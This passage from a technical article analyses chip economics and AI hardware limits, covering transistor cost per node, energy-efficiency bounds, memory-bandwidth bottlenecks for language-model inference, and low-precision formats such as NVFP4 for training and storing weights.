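The table gives a cost of 0.50 at 3 nanometres, whereas multiplying wafer price by area would give 0.37. This is probably because the area row describes logic, while the cost row reflects a whole chip, including SRAM and analogue circuits. The wafer price rises 24 per cent from 5 to 3 nanometres. Dividing 1.24 by TSMC's 1.3-fold density gain for a mixed chip gives a fall in cost of about 4 per cent, which matches the table.

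At 2 nanometres the cost per transistor may have started to rise, but TSMC doesn't publish its prices and the reports conflict. Most put an N2 wafer at around $30,000. For N3, TrendForce, a market research firm, relays one estimate of $20,000 and another of $25,000 to $27,000. If an N3 wafer costs $20,000, each transistor in a mixed chip would be 30 per cent more expensive on N2, even after N2's 15 per cent gain in density. At $26,000, the cost per transistor would stay about the same. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* puts N2 at about twice the price of N5 for a chip that is only 1.5 times as dense, which would make each transistor about a third more expensive than on N5.

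A16 looks worse on this measure. According to HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive*, TSMC has considered charging up to $45,000 for an A16 wafer. A16 is 10 per cent denser than N2, so at that price each transistor would cost 36 per cent more, and buyers would be paying the extra only for better efficiency.

Existing nodes are also getting more expensive, whereas in earlier decades a node became cheaper as it aged. Reuters' *TSMC to raise chipmaking prices by up to 10 percent in 2027*, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that TSMC plans to raise prices by 5 to 10 per cent from the start of 2027, with some increases applying to nodes as old as 28 nanometres. By November, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reported possible increases of up to 20 per cent.

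Transistor costs alone do not determine computing per dollar, because silicon is a small part of what a buyer pays. An N5 wafer costs roughly $15,000 and holds about 60 H100 dies of 814 square millimetres, so each die costs about $250 before allowing for defects. The finished H100 sold for around $30,000 in 2023, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). Memory, packaging and above all Nvidia's margin make up the difference. A 30 per cent rise in the cost of transistors would barely change that price, and competition could lower it considerably even if transistors never got cheaper again.

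### How low can the voltage go?

Efficiency has a firmer limit than cost, and it comes from the same leakage that stopped supply voltage from falling. Some electrons always have enough thermal energy to get through a transistor that is off. At room temperature, the gate voltage has to change by at least 60 millivolts to change that leakage current tenfold. A better gate can approach this minimum but can't go below it. A transistor that passes 100,000 times as much current when on as when off therefore needs its gate voltage to change by at least 300 millivolts, and by more than that to switch quickly.

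Transistors are already close to the limit. The leakage figures that Horowitz and colleagues gave in 2005 imply that changing the current tenfold took 80 millivolts of gate voltage. Experimental transistors at the 2026 VLSI Symposium needed about 70 millivolts.

Chips now run at roughly 0.7 volts. In theory a circuit can work at 36 millivolts, but an "on" transistor would then pass only about four times as much current as an "off" one, and correcting the errors would probably use more energy than the low voltage saved. Ho and colleagues cite simulations in which energy use is lowest at around 0.2 volts, because below that the circuit becomes so slow that leakage outweighs the saving. They also cite an argument that practical chips need 0.5 volts, 0.2 to keep leakage down and 0.3 to drive enough current. Going from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would halve the switching energy, but the industry roadmap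 they use only reaches 0.6 volts.

Wires set another limit, because sending a bit takes energy to charge the wire's capacitance. Capacitance per centimetre depends on the wire's proportions and insulation, so making everything smaller barely changes it. It stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. A smaller chip saves wire energy only because its wires are shorter. According to Ho and colleagues, a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules, moving a single bit across the chip takes 600, and fetching one from external memory takes about 5,000.

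The Landauer limit is the minimum heat that erasing one bit of information must release. It equals Boltzmann's constant times the temperature times the natural logarithm of 2, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Switching a logic gate today takes at least 10⁻¹⁶ joules, more than 30,000 times as much. Designers can gain less than this gap suggests, because protecting a bit from noise takes 10 to 100 times the minimum energy, and an operation switches many transistors and charges the wires between them.

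### Epoch's estimate of the energy limit

Ho and colleagues, who worked at Epoch AI and MIT, combined these effects to estimate how efficient ordinary digital chips could ever become. Their formula adds the energy of the transistors to the energy of the wires:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per length × wire length × wires × voltage²)

They left out leakage, which turned out to be small in most of the cases they considered, and they assumed 4-bit arithmetic. For each quantity they chose a range:

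| Quantity | Most efficient | Least efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Switches, and wires charged, per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance | 0.2 pF/cm | 2 pF/cm |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The figure of 30 switches comes from a bare 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors. Roughly a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in a given cycle. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 has about ten times as many transistors per multiplier as the multiplication requires, which is why their range extends so far.

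They then repeatedly drew random values from the ranges, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and calculated the efficiency limit each time. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. To compare that with the H100's 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, they assumed that a 4-bit operation takes a sixteenth of the energy, which puts the limit at about 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation is a factor of five either way, so the limit could easily be 40 or 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

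By the same conversion, the B200 is slightly closer to the limit. It performs 2,200 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 1,000 watts, which leaves room for efficiency to improve about 130-fold. If efficiency kept rising by 30 per cent a year, as it recently has in leading chips, it would reach the limit in about 19 years. At the 14 per cent a year that TSMC's nodes provide, that would take 37 years. But the conversion overstates the efficiency of the H100 and the B200. A Blackwell GPU is only about 4.5 times as fast in 4 bits as in 16, and compared directly in 4 bits, the limit is about 470 times its efficiency.

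All these figures describe what physics might allow, which is far beyond what the industry plans. The roadmap behind the high end of the ranges runs to 2037 and projects unchanged wire capacitance, gate spacing falling only from 48 to 38 nanometres (hence wires of 190 nanometres), and a supply of 0.6 volts. Putting those three values into the formula with 300 switches, the middle of that range, gives about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, only 11 times the H100's figure and 7 times the B200's. The number of switches is a guess and could be off by a factor of ten, but most of Epoch's 207-fold gain depends on voltages and dimensions that no manufacturer has scheduled.

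By design, the estimate excludes analogue and optical computing, computing inside memory, carbon nanotubes, and reversible logic, which recovers the energy stored in a circuit instead of turning it into heat. Any of these might exceed the limit, but none is close to replacing current chips.

A limit on energy efficiency eventually limits computing per dollar. Electricity for an H100 over five years costs about $3,000 at American industrial prices, a tenth of the chip's price. If chips with the same speed and power use became ten times cheaper, electricity would be half the total cost, and further price cuts would matter less and less.

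### Forecasts of the end

The industry's own predictions of when shrinking will stop have a mixed record. In 2017 a white paper for the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) predicted that conventional shrinking would continue until 2024. After that, according to Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*, there would be no room for the transistor's electrical contacts, and the spacing between gates would settle at 24 nanometres. But gate spacing was still about 48 nanometres at the 3-nanometre node, and imec, a Belgian research institute that works with the chipmakers, projects 42 nanometres for its 2033 node, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*.

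Later roadmaps have slipped too. Around 2021 the IRDS projected a half-pitch (half the distance between neighbouring lines on the chip) of 8 nanometres for 2028. It now projects 8 nanometres for 2033 and 7 nanometres for 2034. The IRDS says this is partly because joint tuning of design and process, together with advanced packaging, has reduced the need for finer lines, and because moving the power wires to the back of the chip shrinks a cell without making any feature smaller.

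That explanation is only half convincing, because the cheaper ways manufacturers found to add density have made up for only part of the missing shrinkage. Density growth slowed from 44 per cent a year between N16 and N7 to 11 per cent since N5. 3D InCites' *3D Integration Themes Become a Reality at IEDM 2024* (2025) reports that Victor Moroz of Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, said at the 2024 conference that the shortening of the transistor's channel was nearly over. The ultra-thin materials that might replace silicon in the channel still needed work.

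Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) made a more precise prediction, using data on 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021. It found that two variables, process size and the number of cores, explained almost all of the growth in speed. Its model extends both trends until they hit a limit. Process size stops shrinking between 0.7 and about 3 nanometres, with a median date of 2030. The number of cores grows until each core has as few transistors as it can work with, at a median date of 2033. The model predicts that GPU speed will level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ ordinary 32-bit operations per second.

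It is too early to say whether that is right. The H100 does 6.7 × 10¹³ such operations per second, two-thirds of the lower end of the predicted range. If 32-bit speed kept growing at its historical 35 per cent a year, it would pass the top of the range in about 2031.

The forecast has two weaknesses that matter more than its dates. First, it leaves out tensor cores, which now do most of the work in AI chips. The B200's tensor cores already exceed 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and ordinary 32-bit speed could plateau without AI developers noticing. Second, the model treats process size as a physical dimension. Epoch checked that the two had moved together in the past, but node names no longer track the size of a chip's features. Imec's roadmap reaches "0.7 nm" in 2033 and "0.3 nm" by 2038, past the point where shrinking must stop in the model. This is possible because the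 gates are still 42 nanometres apart.

Imec expects density to come from stacking transistors instead. Logic uses two kinds of transistor side by side, one that conducts when its input is high and one that conducts when it is low. In Imec's roadmap, one sits on top of the other from 2033, in a design called the complementary FET (CFET). TSMC is also developing CFETs and has built a working six-transistor SRAM cell from stacked pairs. Epoch's model does not account for stacking of any kind.

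## How much of a node's gain reaches a language model?

Faster arithmetic speeds up a language model only when arithmetic is the bottleneck. Often the bottleneck is memory, which a new node does little to speed up. In *Defying Moore*, Davies and Sankaralingam estimate that moving from 12 to 3 nanometres makes arithmetic 14.5 times as fast on a chip of the same size, but a language model at most 2.9 times as fast.

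### The roofline

A program's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Multiplying that by the chip's memory bandwidth, the bytes it can move per second, gives the fastest rate at which memory can keep the arithmetic units supplied. No program can beat that rate or the chip's peak, so:

achievable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

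Engineers call this rule the roofline, because a graph of speed against intensity climbs in a straight line and then goes flat.

Nvidia's B300, the GPU in the GB300, can do about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read 8 trillion bytes per second, so it needs about 310 operations per byte to compute at full speed. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes 2 billion operations and moves 6 million bytes, including the result. That is about 330 operations per byte, just enough for the B300 to run at that speed.

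A model writing an answer falls far short of this. It produces one token at a time, in a phase called decode, and the chip has to read all the weights the model uses for each token. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, so for a single user the chip does 16 billion operations on 16 billion bytes, an intensity of 1. Reading the weights takes 2 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.0064 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle 99.7 per cent of the time.

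The usual remedy is batching, which means producing the next token for many users in one step. With 310 users, the chip reads the weights only once but does 310 times as much arithmetic, so the reading and the arithmetic each take 2 milliseconds. If a new node doubled the arithmetic speed but did not speed up memory, an operator with fewer than 310 users per step would gain nothing.

### Where batching stops helping

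That calculation covers only the weights. A model also keeps a KV cache, which stores two lists of numbers, keys and values, for every earlier token of a conversation. The model reads the whole cache again for each new token. Users share the weights, but each has a separate cache.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured the effect in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (2026), using a B300 running Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, in conversations of about 16,000 tokens. The weights take up about 2 gigabytes, and each conversation's cache takes up another 1.9. The table combines their figures with the roofline.

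| Per decode step | 1 user | 16 users |
|---|---|---|
| Weights read | 2 GB | 2 GB |
| KV caches read | 1.9 GB | 30 GB |
| Operations | 7.2 billion | 115 billion |
| Operations per byte | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Roofline limit, trillion operations per second | 15 | 28 |
| Measured, trillion operations per second | 3 | 17 |

Going from one user to sixteen only doubled the intensity. Adding more users can't raise it above about 3.8, because each user adds another 1.9 gigabytes to read. Even with sixteen users, the chip ran at less than 1 per cent of its 16-bit peak.

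Memory capacity is also a problem. The 310 users that would balance the weights need nearly 600 gigabytes of cache in total, but Nvidia's Rubin has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's Maia 300 swaps raw compute for a 2.5x memory bandwidth gain*. A single conversation of 128,000 tokens takes about 15 gigabytes of cache.

Batching reduced energy use from 994 millijoules per token with one user to 347 with sixteen, but each user waited about three times as long for a token, 6.35 milliseconds instead of 2.15.

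The measured speeds fall below the roofline because every step took about 1.6 milliseconds that memory traffic doesn't account for. Manohararajah and Thangarasa blame the layers of software and control hardware between a model and the arithmetic units, though they did not profile the software to confirm this. They work for Exstill, a startup designing a competing chip, and used standard serving software without tuning it. Better software would raise the measured speeds but not change the number of bytes, which follows from the published dimensions of the model and the 16-bit format of the cache.

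### From 12 nanometres to 3

Davies and Sankaralingam studied how much a better node helps when only part of the work depends on arithmetic. They sorted the operations in six neural networks from MLPerf, a standard set of benchmarks, by what limited each one's speed on a GPU. They classed an operation as compute-bound if it used more than 20 per cent of the tensor cores' capacity or more than 50 per cent of the ordinary units'. Of the remaining operations, those that used more than half of the memory bandwidth were bandwidth-bound. The rest were latency-bound, which usually means they were too small or too irregular to fill the chip.

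Their formula is Amdahl's rule with three parts. Each share is a fraction of the running time on the old chip:

speedup = 1 ÷ (compute share ÷ compute speedup + bandwidth share ÷ bandwidth speedup + latency share ÷ latency speedup)

Going from 12 to 3 nanometres, they fit 6.7 times as many arithmetic units into the same area and run them 2.165 times as fast, which gives the factor of 14.5. They hold memory bandwidth fixed, because it depends on the memory chips and even old nodes can connect to fast ones. Latency-bound work speeds up by some power of the extra area. They try powers from 0.25 to 1, and a square root reproduces their main result:

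| Type of work | Share of time at 12 nm | Speedup | Time left at 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-bound | 0.64 | 14.5 | 0.04 |
| Bandwidth-bound | 0.26 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Latency-bound | 0.10 | 2.6 | 0.04 |
| Total | 1.00 | 2.9 | 0.34 |

At 3 nanometres, the chip spends three-quarters of its time on work limited by bandwidth, so even infinitely fast arithmetic would raise the total speedup to only about 3.3 times.

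Most of the gain comes early:

| Speed relative to 12 nm | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models (64% compute-bound) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Many other MLPerf networks (50%) | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

Going from 7 to 3 nanometres makes language models run 1.45 times as fast. The last step, from 5 to 3, adds about 12 per cent to their speed, although by the same scaling figures it makes arithmetic nearly 1.8 times as fast.

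### How far to trust the 2.9

To check the formula, Davies and Sankaralingam predicted how much faster Nvidia's A100 would run each network than the older V100, then timed both.

| Network | Task | Measured speedup | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Classifying images | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| SSD-ResNet34 | Finding objects in images | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| BERT | Language | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| DLRM | Recommendations | 1.2 | 1.8 |
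| RNN-T | Recognising speech | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| UNET | Medical images | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The predictions are close except for DLRM, which is mostly latency-bound, and the errors are overestimates. But the test covers only how the formula adds up the parts. The speedup of each part comes from the two GPUs' actual peak speeds and bandwidths, and the A100 has about 1.7 times the V100's bandwidth. If bandwidth also rose 1.7-fold between 12 and 3 nanometres, the total speedup in the worked case would be 4.2 instead of 2.9. Holding bandwidth fixed helps isolate what the node contributes, but the result would be a poor forecast of the next GPU's speedup.

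The shares are less reliable, because the formula requires shares from the old chip and the 64 per cent describes BERT on a hypothetical 3-nanometre chip twice as fast as the H100. On the V100, whose node is close to 12 nanometres, BERT spent 72 per cent of its time on compute-bound work and 25 per cent on bandwidth-bound work. With those shares the formula gives 3.2. Across all six networks, the V100's shares give results from 1.7 for ResNet50 to 4.5 for RNN-T, so 2.9 is not a general upper limit.

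BERT, which Google released in 2018, is also an odd stand-in for a chatbot because it reads a whole passage at once instead of writing token by token. Its workload is more like training, or like the phase in which a chatbot reads its prompt, when the chip uses each weight it fetches for thousands of tokens. Those phases can be more compute-bound than BERT and gain more than 2.9-fold. Decode with long conversations is close to the opposite extreme, in which a step waits only on memory and the formula gives a speedup of 1, or no gain.

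The factor of 14.5 is itself a high estimate. According to the article's scaling table, a chip with 6.7 times as many circuits, each drawing 43 per cent as much power, would draw nearly three times as much power in total. Few buyers would accept that increase at every node step. If the chip drew less power, its arithmetic would gain less speed, and so would the language model.

### A 12-nanometre chip against the A100 and H100

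If newer nodes add so little, a better-designed chip on an old node might match one on a newer node. Davies and Sankaralingam tested this with Galileo, a design that exists only in simulation. Galileo is a grid of small tiles, each with a simple processor core, a unit that does the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, and a slice of the on-chip memory. GPUs constantly move values in and out of memory and need large batches to stay busy. In Galileo, a small extra core in each tile sends data to other tiles before they need it, and can reach many tiles with one transmission. Galileo therefore runs well on smaller batches and needs less bandwidth.

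They sized one version, G7, to match the A100 and another, G5, to compete with the H100:

| | G7 | A100 | G5 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node | 12 nm | 7 nm | 12 nm | 5 nm |
| Die area, mm² | 498 | 840 | 830 | 840 |
| Peak 16-bit speed, trillion operations per second | 324 | 312 | 590 | 756 |
| Power, watts | 200 | 250 | 350 | 350 |
| Memory, GB | 16 | 40 | 32 | 80 |
| Inference speed relative to the GPU | 2.5 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
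| Training speed relative to the GPU | 2.2 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Inference work per joule relative to the GPU | 7 | 1 | 3.8 | 1 |

G7 has almost the same peak throughput as the A100, so it outperforms the A100 by keeping its arithmetic units busier. A G5 with the same peak throughput as the H100 would be larger than the biggest die that manufacturing equipment can print. Even if it could be made, it would train BERT more slowly than the H100, because the H100 converts much of that work to 8-bit numbers.

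I would not read much into the G5's lead of 10 to 40 per cent.

The H100 figures are based on Nvidia's published speedups over the A100, not on a test. The specification in the table is also for a slower version of the H100; the fastest does 990 trillion operations per second. The result against the A100 is more reliable, but it comes from a simulation, which leaves out problems that arise in building a chip and writing its software. Each version of Galileo also has less than half the memory of the GPU it is compared with, which would be a disadvantage in today's long conversations.

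### How fast memory has improved

AI chips keep most of their data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor in the same package. At the rates in Epoch AI's 2023 data, memory bandwidth grows roughly sixfold in a decade while arithmetic speed grows roughly twentyfold, a gap that engineers call the memory wall.

More recent chips don't all fit that pattern. From the H100 to the B300, bandwidth rose 2.4-fold and 16-bit speed 2.5-fold, so the ratio between them hardly changed. Arithmetic speed grew faster than bandwidth mainly through narrower number formats. The next table shows how many users each chip must serve per step before arithmetic becomes the limit. It uses each chip's fastest format, excludes speedups from skipping zeros, and counts only the weights.

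| Chip | Format | Peak, trillion operations per second | Bandwidth, TB/s | Users to reach balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 8-bit | 1,980 | 3.3 | 300 |
| B300 | 4-bit | 15,000 | 8 | 470 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 4-bit | 10,100 | 7.1 | 360 |
| Microsoft Maia 300 | 4-bit | 13,800 | 18 | 190 |

The jump in the last row comes from HBM4, the newest generation of this memory. Maia 200 has six stacks of the previous generation, according to ServeTheHome, which works out to 1.2 terabytes per second per stack. Maia 300 has eight HBM4 stacks at 2.25 terabytes per second each. The newer stacks are almost twice as fast but hold the same 36 gigabytes each, so Maia 300's extra capacity comes entirely from having more stacks.

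HBM4 does not make each memory access start sooner. In Stanford lecture slides, the computer architect John Hennessy points out that HBM improves bandwidth but not latency, and he expects memory to keep falling behind the pace of Moore's law.

Energy follows a similar pattern. Manohararajah and Thangarasa cite work by Google engineers which found that the energy of an arithmetic operation fell by a factor of 2.1 to 4.3 between 45 and 7 nanometres. The energy to drive a given length of wire fell by less than half, and reaching external memory over a conventional connection took as much energy as before. Moving the memory into the package did reduce the energy needed to reach it, but AI chips already use in-package memory.

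### Maia 300

Microsoft's Maia 300, a custom inference chip due in 2027, is a chip that a designer guided by the roofline might build. Its peak speeds, given in the table above from ServerNews' *Microsoft представила ИИ-ускорители Azure Maia 300*, are about 36 per cent higher than Maia 200's, while its bandwidth is 2.5 times as high. ETV Bharat's *Microsoft Announces Next-Generation Custom AI Chip Maia 300 For AI Inference* (2026) reports Microsoft's view that moving data now holds back large inference systems more than raw computing power does, which is its reason for the design.

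The power figures show the same choice. Maia 300 may draw 950 watts, compared with 750 for Maia 200. At that power, peak arithmetic per watt rises by only 8 per cent, while bandwidth per watt doubles. Maia 300's compute dies are made on TSMC's N2P process, for which TSMC promises much larger power savings. Microsoft has probably used most of the saving for memory and the links between chips.

Microsoft expects a full Maia 300 rack to produce up to seven times as many tokens as a Maia 200 rack. Hardwareluxx's *Microsoft Maia 300* notes that the new rack holds 96 accelerators and the old one 48, which leaves a gain of up to 3.5 times per chip. Bandwidth accounts for a factor of 2.5. The remaining factor of 1.4 would have to come from other sources, such as narrower storage formats, faster links, or on-chip SRAM that lets software access the HBM less often. These are Microsoft's projections,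 and nobody outside the company has measured the chip.

### Getting more work from each byte

Model developers can also raise arithmetic intensity without waiting for new memory, for example by shrinking the KV cache. Qwen3-1.7B uses 16 parallel "query heads" to look back over a conversation. They share 8 sets of keys and values, so two heads use each stored number. If all 16 shared one set, the cache would be an eighth of the size. In the sixteen-user example, each step would then read about 6 gigabytes instead of 32, and intensity would rise from 3.6 to about 20 operations per byte. That is still far below 310, and the model might lose some accuracy.

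Storing the cache in fewer bits helps in the same way. Qwen's cache used 16 bits per number, and using 8 would halve its size. Maia 300 supports storage formats of less than 3 bits, according to TechRadar. When many users' conversations start with the same instructions, the operator can also keep one copy of that part of the cache and read it once for all of them.

In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass, instead of generating them one at a time. Each weight and cached number the large model reads therefore serves several tokens. Batching does this for the weights but not for the cache. Manohararajah and Thangarasa simulate speedups of up to 6.6-fold for single users of large open models, with the small model running on a chip they designed but have not built. Wrong predictions waste arithmetic, which adds little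 time when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle but more when a large batch keeps them busy.

Some changes in model design have the opposite effect. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, which saves arithmetic, but different users' tokens need different weights. If each token uses an eighth of the weights, the operator needs about eight times as many users per step to reach the same balance between arithmetic and memory reads.

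Where these methods succeed, new nodes speed up models more. Suppose they left a model's work 80 per cent compute-bound and only 10 per cent bandwidth-bound at 12 nanometres. Moving to 3 nanometres would speed it up 5.2-fold instead of 2.9-fold, according to Davies and Sankaralingam's formula.

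## How much is left to gain from smaller numbers and skipped zeros?

Dally attributes a factor of 64 in Nvidia's 5,000-fold gain to narrower number formats and skipped zeros together, neither of which needed a new process node. The formats are now down to 4 bits, so they can be halved only twice more, to 2 bits and then to 1.

### What a halving saves

The table shows how many pairs of bits a multiplier has to combine and how much data the chip has to move. The number of pairs grows with the square of the bit width, while the amount of data grows only in proportion to it.

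| Bits per number | Pairs of bits to combine | Data to move, relative to 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 1 |
| 8 | 64 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 16 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/16 |

Going from 16 bits to 4 removes 240 of the 256 pairs of bits that a multiplication has to combine, so going from 4 bits to 1 can remove only 15 more. By then, other operations use most of the energy. The chip adds up thousands of products, and the running total has to stay wide or it loses digits. If energy grows with the square of the number of bits, the 45-nanometre figures in Dally's 2023 slides imply that a 4-bit multiplication should take about 0.05 picojoules, compared with 0.1 for a 32-bit addition and 5 for reading 32 bits from a small on-chip memory. Area follows the same square rule roughly. A 32-bit multiplier is 12 times as large as an 8-bit one, while the rule predicts 16 times.

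In a research accelerator that Nvidia built for neural networks, arithmetic used just under half of the energy, and memory and data movement used the rest. If halving the bit width cut the energy for arithmetic to a quarter and the energy for everything else to a half, the energy per operation would fall by a factor of 2.6. A real chip would save less, because the running totals would still need the same number of bits.

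Peak speeds also depend on how much silicon the designer gives each number format. According to Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), the GB200 is four times as fast in 4 bits as in 16, and the GB300 is six times as fast. For Rubin, Tom's Hardware lists 4,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 17,500 trillion at 8 and 35,000 trillion at 4. Speed rises more than fourfold from 16 to 8 bits, probably because Nvidia used little of the new silicon for 16-bit arithmetic.

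### How a group of numbers shares one scale

A 4-bit number has only sixteen codes, which Nvidia's chips use for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. A layer's weights might all lie between −0.1 and 0.1 and would all round to zero, so the software first divides them by a scale factor. Block-scaled formats give each small group of numbers its own scale factor.

Nvidia's NVFP4 format uses groups of 16 numbers. The table shows four numbers from a group whose largest number is 4.5. The scale is 4.5 ÷ 6 = 0.75, so dividing by the scale turns the largest number into exactly 6.

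| Step | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | −1.2 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| Divided by 0.75 | 0.4 | −1.6 | 2.93 | 6 |
| Rounded to a 4-bit value | 0.5 | −1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Multiplied by 0.75 again | 0.375 | −1.125 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| Result in MXFP4 | 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 4 |

The last row shows MXFP4, an industry-standard format that has groups of 32 and allows only powers of two as scales. The scale therefore has to round up from 0.75 to 1, and the largest error grows from 0.075 to 0.5.

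The scales take up space too:

bits per value = bits per number + bits per scale ÷ numbers per group

Both formats use 8-bit scales, so NVFP4 really takes 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits per value and MXFP4 takes 4.25. (NVFP4 also keeps one 32-bit factor for each whole matrix, which adds almost nothing.)

Small groups limit the damage from outliers. If the group in the table also contained a 45, the scale would rise to 7.5. The first two numbers would become zero and the other two would both become 3.75. In the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture, Dally describes another remedy, clipping the few largest values to a chosen maximum. This makes those values less accurate but all the others more accurate. He reckons it makes 4-bit numbers work almost as well as 6-bit ones. On a 5-nanometre test chip in his slides, supporting shared scales added only 0.8 per cent to the energy.

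### Training in 4 bits

Narrow numbers are riskier in training than in inference. Training makes hundreds of thousands of small corrections to each weight, and rounding errors in the corrections can add up. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models at different precisions and found that cutting bits acts like removing weights from the model:

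effective size = number of weights × (1 − e^(−bits ÷ γ))³

Here γ is a constant fitted to the results. The cube is there because the weights, the values passed between layers and the attention cache all lose precision together. Using fewer bits also reduces the compute needed for each training step, so the developer can train a larger model on the same budget. The best balance between precision and model size came at 7 to 8 bits. Below 4 bits, models would have to be more than four times as large to make up for the lost precision.

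Later studies have found a lower optimum. The largest models Kumar and colleagues trained had 1.7 billion weights, and they noted that changes to a model's design can close much of the gap. Sun et al. (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training*, put the best precision between 4 and 8 bits. *QuEST* (2025) reports stable training even with 1-bit weights and activations (the values passed between layers), but its best results came at 4 bits, which did slightly better than 3 bits and consistently better than any higher precision. The optimum also depends on the chip. Kumar and colleagues assumed that a 4-bit operation takes a quarter as much time as a 16-bit one, but at the GB300's peak speeds it takes a sixth.

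Nvidia has since trained much larger models in NVFP4. The last column below shows how much worse their loss was, meaning their error in predicting the next token.

| Model | Published | Weights | Tokens | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12B hybrid | September 2025 | 12 billion | 10 trillion | Under 1%, rising to just over 1.5% at the end (against 8-bit) |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 550 billion | 20 trillion | Under 0.4% on average (against short 16-bit continuations) |
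| Nemotron-H 8B | October 2026 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | Under 1.2% (against 16-bit) |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | October 2026 | 30 billion | 1 trillion | Under 0.81% (against 16-bit) |

The second row comes from *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and the last two from *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026).

The smallest gap is also the least certain. Nvidia measured it by switching copies of Nemotron 3 Ultra to 16 bits at three points in the training run, training each for another 74 billion tokens and comparing the losses. A model trained in 16 bits from the start, which Nvidia did not train, might be further ahead.

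On most tests the 12-billion-weight model matched its 8-bit version. It scored 62.58 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, against 62.62, though it was about three points worse at coding. But closing a small gap in loss can take many more training tokens. When Nvidia trained an 8-billion-weight model in both 4-bit formats, MXFP4 finished about one percentage point behind NVFP4 and needed 36 per cent more tokens to catch up. At that rate, closing a gap of 1.2 per cent would take about 45 per cent more tokens, cutting a fourfold speedup to less than threefold. This estimate is rough because it rests on one model, and developers can close much of the gap by finishing the run in 16 bits.

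*Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026), a theoretical paper, also suggests that low precision need not limit how far a model's error can fall, as long as the model and the training run keep growing, but that it makes the error fall more slowly as compute increases.

All four runs in the table kept about 15 per cent of the layers in higher precision, mostly at the end of the network. They also rounded the corrections to the weights so that the errors average out. For example, 2.2 becomes 2 four times out of five and 3 one time in five. Agrusa and colleagues found that, even with improved versions of these techniques, the 8-billion-weight model became unstable after 300 billion tokens if every layer used 4 bits.

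That may not be a general rule. In *Dory1.0-4B*, Fishman, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on 4.5 trillion tokens without exempting the first or last layers. Their design repeatedly rescales the values inside the network to a standard length, which may have helped, but they don't report a loss gap.

They report that training in NVFP4 was only about 20 per cent faster than in 16 bits, on hardware whose peak speed is at least four times as high in 4 bits. Speeding up only about a fifth of the original running time fourfold would give the same result. Attention, normalisation and weight updates stay in wider formats, and converting numbers to NVFP4 also takes time. Larger models should gain more because they spend more of their time on big matrix multiplications.

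### Storing weights below 3 bits

A trained model can store its weights in fewer bits than it uses for arithmetic. The chip reads these low-precision weights from memory and expands them to 16 bits just before multiplying, which saves memory and bandwidth but no arithmetic.

In *1-Bit Wonder*, Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how far this can go by training three models whose weights each take up about 7.8 gigabytes. They simulated the rounding during training so that the two models with fewer bits per weight could adapt to it. The bit widths include the shared scales.

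| | 4 billion weights, 16 bits | 12 billion weights, 4.25 bits | 31 billion weights, 1.25 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 33.2 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 15.2 | 18.3 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 27.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
| Tokens per second, one user | 89 | 79 | 61 |

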